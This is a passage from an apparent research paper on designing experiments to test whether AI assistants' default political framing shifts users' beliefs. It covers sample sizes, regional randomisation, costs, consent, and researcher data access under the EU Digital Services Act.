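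It is hard to write two instructions that differ only in which side they favour. Velez and colleagues wanted their chatbot to mention basic income equally often whether it argued for or against it, so they tested drafts on the opening messages of real conversations. The first draft mentioned basic income in 8 of 40 conversations (20%) when arguing for it and 2 of 40 (5%) when arguing against it. After automated revision, the rates were 30% and 23%. But in the first week of the trial, 29% of participants with the favourable instruction saw a mention, compared with 16% of those with the unfavourable one. Researchers should therefore check the chatbot's answers during a trial as well as before it.

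An experiment could also give half of participants the left-leaning wording on abortion and the right-leaning wording on immigration, and give the other half the reverse. Each half would serve as the comparison for the other on every topic, and no one would use an assistant that leans the same way on everything. But this design can't detect a shift in people's general political outlook.

Recruitment limits the size of such a trial. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would require about 19,400 people at the start, if a fifth of them skip the final survey. At Velez and colleagues' recruitment rate, enrolling that many would take 30 million invitations, but the voter files of the three states they used contain only 12.1 million usable email addresses.

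### Randomising whole regions

When researchers randomise individuals, people in one group can influence people in the other. If someone whose assistant uses the term "heartbeat law" persuades a neighbour whose assistant uses "six-week ban", the measured difference between the groups shrinks even though the effect on the country has grown. Randomising regions puts most neighbours in the same group, and the survey can include people who have never used an assistant.

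The price is precision. People in the same region tend to think alike, so 500 interviews in one place are less informative than 500 across the country. The design effect is the factor by which this inflates the required sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of people interviewed per region and r is the share of the variation in opinions that lies between regions. Suppose a trial has 200 regions with 500 interviews each, and r is 0.02. The design effect is then 1 + 499 × 0.02 ≈ 11. The 100,000 interviews are worth about 9,100 scattered ones, and the trial can detect an effect of about 0.06 SD.

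More interviews in each region would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would lower the smallest detectable effect only to 0.056 SD, whereas spreading the same 100,000 interviews over 1,000 regions would lower it to 0.03 SD. The researchers could also reach 0.03 SD with 200 regions if past surveys or election results predicted four fifths of the variation between regions.

Even a shift of 0.03 SD is large for a whole population. If half of adults use the assistant, a tenth of those users ask about the subject, and their beliefs shift by 0.17 SD, the average shift across all adults is 0.0085 SD. Spillovers would have to make that average three and a half times larger for the better of these trials to detect it reliably.

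Varying the share of users who get the new default would isolate the spillovers. A company could give it to 10% of users in some regions and 90% in others, then compare the opinions of users who kept the old default across the two groups of regions. If those opinions differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must have come from other people or local media. Researchers with less money could survey the people who live with participants, much as Chen and Yang compared roommates in Beijing.

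As with Fox News, comparing regions misses effects that they all share, such as those of a national newspaper that adopts the assistant's wording. Some people would also see another region's default because they travel or because companies sometimes misjudge where a user is. A company that introduces a new default gradually could randomise the order of regions with little extra effort, but the comparison would end once the last region had switched.

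### What the trials would cost

The table estimates what each design would need to detect a difference of 0.02 SD between groups. It uses the rates Velez and colleagues paid: $2 for each weekly survey, $4 for each week of regular use and $10 for the final survey. Eight weeks with seven weekly surveys and a final one would cost $56 per person, excluding salaries, software and recruitment.

| Design | People | Payments | Main weakness |
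|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, one short survey | 78,400 users | $160,000 | Only the company can run it |
| Encouragement to switch | 19,400 recruits | $1.1 million | Compares whole products |
| Researchers' own assistant | 19,400 recruits | $1.1 million | Volunteers differ from ordinary users |
| Regions, 100 interviews in each | 234,000 residents of 2,340 regions | $2.3 million | Misses effects that reach every region |

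In the encouragement design, a difference of 0.02 SD between the groups would mean an effect of 0.067 SD on those who switched, if 30% did. The holdout is by far the cheapest design because the product already has users, and nobody has to pay them to use it.

### What to measure

Researchers should choose perhaps 20 topics on which an audit finds that the two defaults differ, and record in advance which way they expect each difference to move opinions. The main outcome would be the average shift in the predicted direction. Testing this average avoids the extra false positives of 20 separate tests and gives a more precise estimate than any single topic. If every topic shifts by 0.034 SD and opinions on different topics correlate at 0.2, detecting the average shift takes about 3,300 people per group, compared with 13,600 for a single topic.

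The survey should also include placebo topics and measure the spread of opinions as well as the average. If opinions roughly follow a bell curve, a trial with 39,200 people per group could detect a change of about 1.4% in the standard deviation.

Testing people's factual knowledge as well as their opinions helps to show whether a shift in opinion came from better information. If one default changes people's views on abortion, better information is a more likely explanation when those people also know more about how far into pregnancy most abortions take place than when their knowledge has stayed the same or declined.

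Some behaviour is easy to observe, such as whether participants donate part of their fee to a campaign or sign a real petition when offered the chance. If researchers recruit from voter files, they can also look up whether each participant voted, though not for whom, even if that person stopped answering surveys.

A follow-up after several months should be in the budget from the start. If half of a 0.034 SD effect remained by then, detecting it would take four times as many people as detecting the original effect, so the follow-up should determine the size of the trial.

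### Which results would settle it

The most convincing positive result would be a shift in beliefs in the predicted direction on the audited topics and none on the placebo topics. The shift should be concentrated among people who asked about the audited topics and still be detectable months later. It should also be larger where the two defaults differ more, although with 20 topics the correlation between difference and shift would have to exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance. This result would establish that defaults change users' beliefs, but a claim about a whole population would also require an estimate that includes people who don't use the assistant.

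If opinions on placebo topics moved just as much, the cause would probably be something other than the audited framing, such as one version being more likeable. A shift away from the assistant's lean would suggest that users had noticed the lean and reacted against it. If the average opinion stayed the same but opinions became more spread out, the default would be changing beliefs without favouring either side.

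To refute the claim, a trial has to show that the answers differed between groups, that people read them, and that the effect on beliefs was close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval. How narrow is a matter of judgement, because no feasible study could rule out an effect as small as the one that would have reversed the 537-vote result in Florida in 2000. A reasonable threshold is 0.02 SD, or one percentage point on an evenly split question. If the default had no effect, a trial with 39,200 people per group, or 7,800 with good baseline measurements, would have an 80% chance of ruling out a shift that large in the predicted direction.

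The eight-week trial was not precise enough for this. Even if its estimate had been exactly zero, the interval would have included effects as large as 0.035 SD. Velez and colleagues write that effects of the size they found "could matter in a close election".

A trial that covers only users can still help bound the effect on a whole country. If it rules out an effect of 0.02 SD or more among users, and half of adults use the assistant, the direct effect on the population is below half a percentage point. Spillovers would have to at least double that effect for the total to reach a full point.

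### Updates and rival assistants

A model update during a trial can change the difference between the two groups. In a holdout, the company would have to keep running the old model for one group, and some of those users might leave because it is worse. Researchers should survey everyone they assigned to a group, including those who left. Researchers who run their own assistant can choose a model version that will remain available and apply any other change to all groups.

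Many people also use more than one assistant. If participants take 40% of their political questions to other assistants, and the effect is proportional to exposure, the effect falls by 40% and the required sample nearly triples. If those assistants have the same lean, the trial measures only what one company's choice adds to an environment that already leans that way.

### Consent

The ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the eight-week trial exempt, and the researchers set up instant alerts for unsafe conversations. The consent form mentioned persuasion, which may have weakened the effect. A trial of defaults could instead tell people they will get one of two versions of the assistant that word their answers differently, and explain the details afterwards.

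A holdout is easier to defend in one respect, because every user already gets some default without having agreed to it. Randomly assigning two versions that the company considers equally good therefore exposes nobody to an unusual risk. That defence fails if the company expects one version to mislead people. It is weaker if the company wants to learn how to influence its users, which is a reason to have outsiders choose the questions and publish the results.

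Regional trials raise a harder problem because they are designed to detect effects on people who never agreed to take part. If the default does change beliefs, a trial during an election campaign could change who wins a close district. Researchers could avoid campaigns and choose topics that are not on any ballot. They could also vary which group of regions gets which framing from topic to topic, so that neither group gets an assistant with an overall lean.

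### What European law gives researchers

Outside researchers can analyse a holdout only if the company shares its data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines, but only for research on systemic risks, which include harm to civic discourse and elections. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. As of early November, its list included no other standalone AI assistant. X is on the list, but Grok is not listed separately.

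Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that OpenAI's new obligations start in January 2027. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and they consider it an open question whether the rules cover answers the model gives without searching the web. Those answers matter just as much for a study of default framing.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives A/B test results, changelogs and records of what individual users saw as examples of data that researchers can request. An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions, so a holdout is one kind. The tests the regulation mentions take place before a feature's release, whereas a holdout continues afterwards, but the list is not exhaustive, so it does not rule out holdouts.

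A company cannot refuse a request for data merely by citing its commercial interests, but it can object that the data do not exist. Researchers could therefore request the results of a holdout that OpenAI had already run, but they could not use the procedure to make the company run one. Many A/B tests probably measure how much people use a product but not what they believe.

Researchers had also had little success with the procedure by the autumn of 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them. Regulators had still not approved any in September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that Bruns summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine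 write that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their failed request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. They had not proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start.

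The Irish regulator is also responsible for ChatGPT. A team that applied in early January 2027 might get a decision around the end of April, and would need a separate application to compare ChatGPT with X.

Successful applicants would still have to survey people, because conversation records seldom show what a user believes about abortion law, let alone what they believed a year earlier. Researchers who recruit their own panel can ask its members to download and share their conversations. This requires no regulator's approval and can cover every assistant a person uses.
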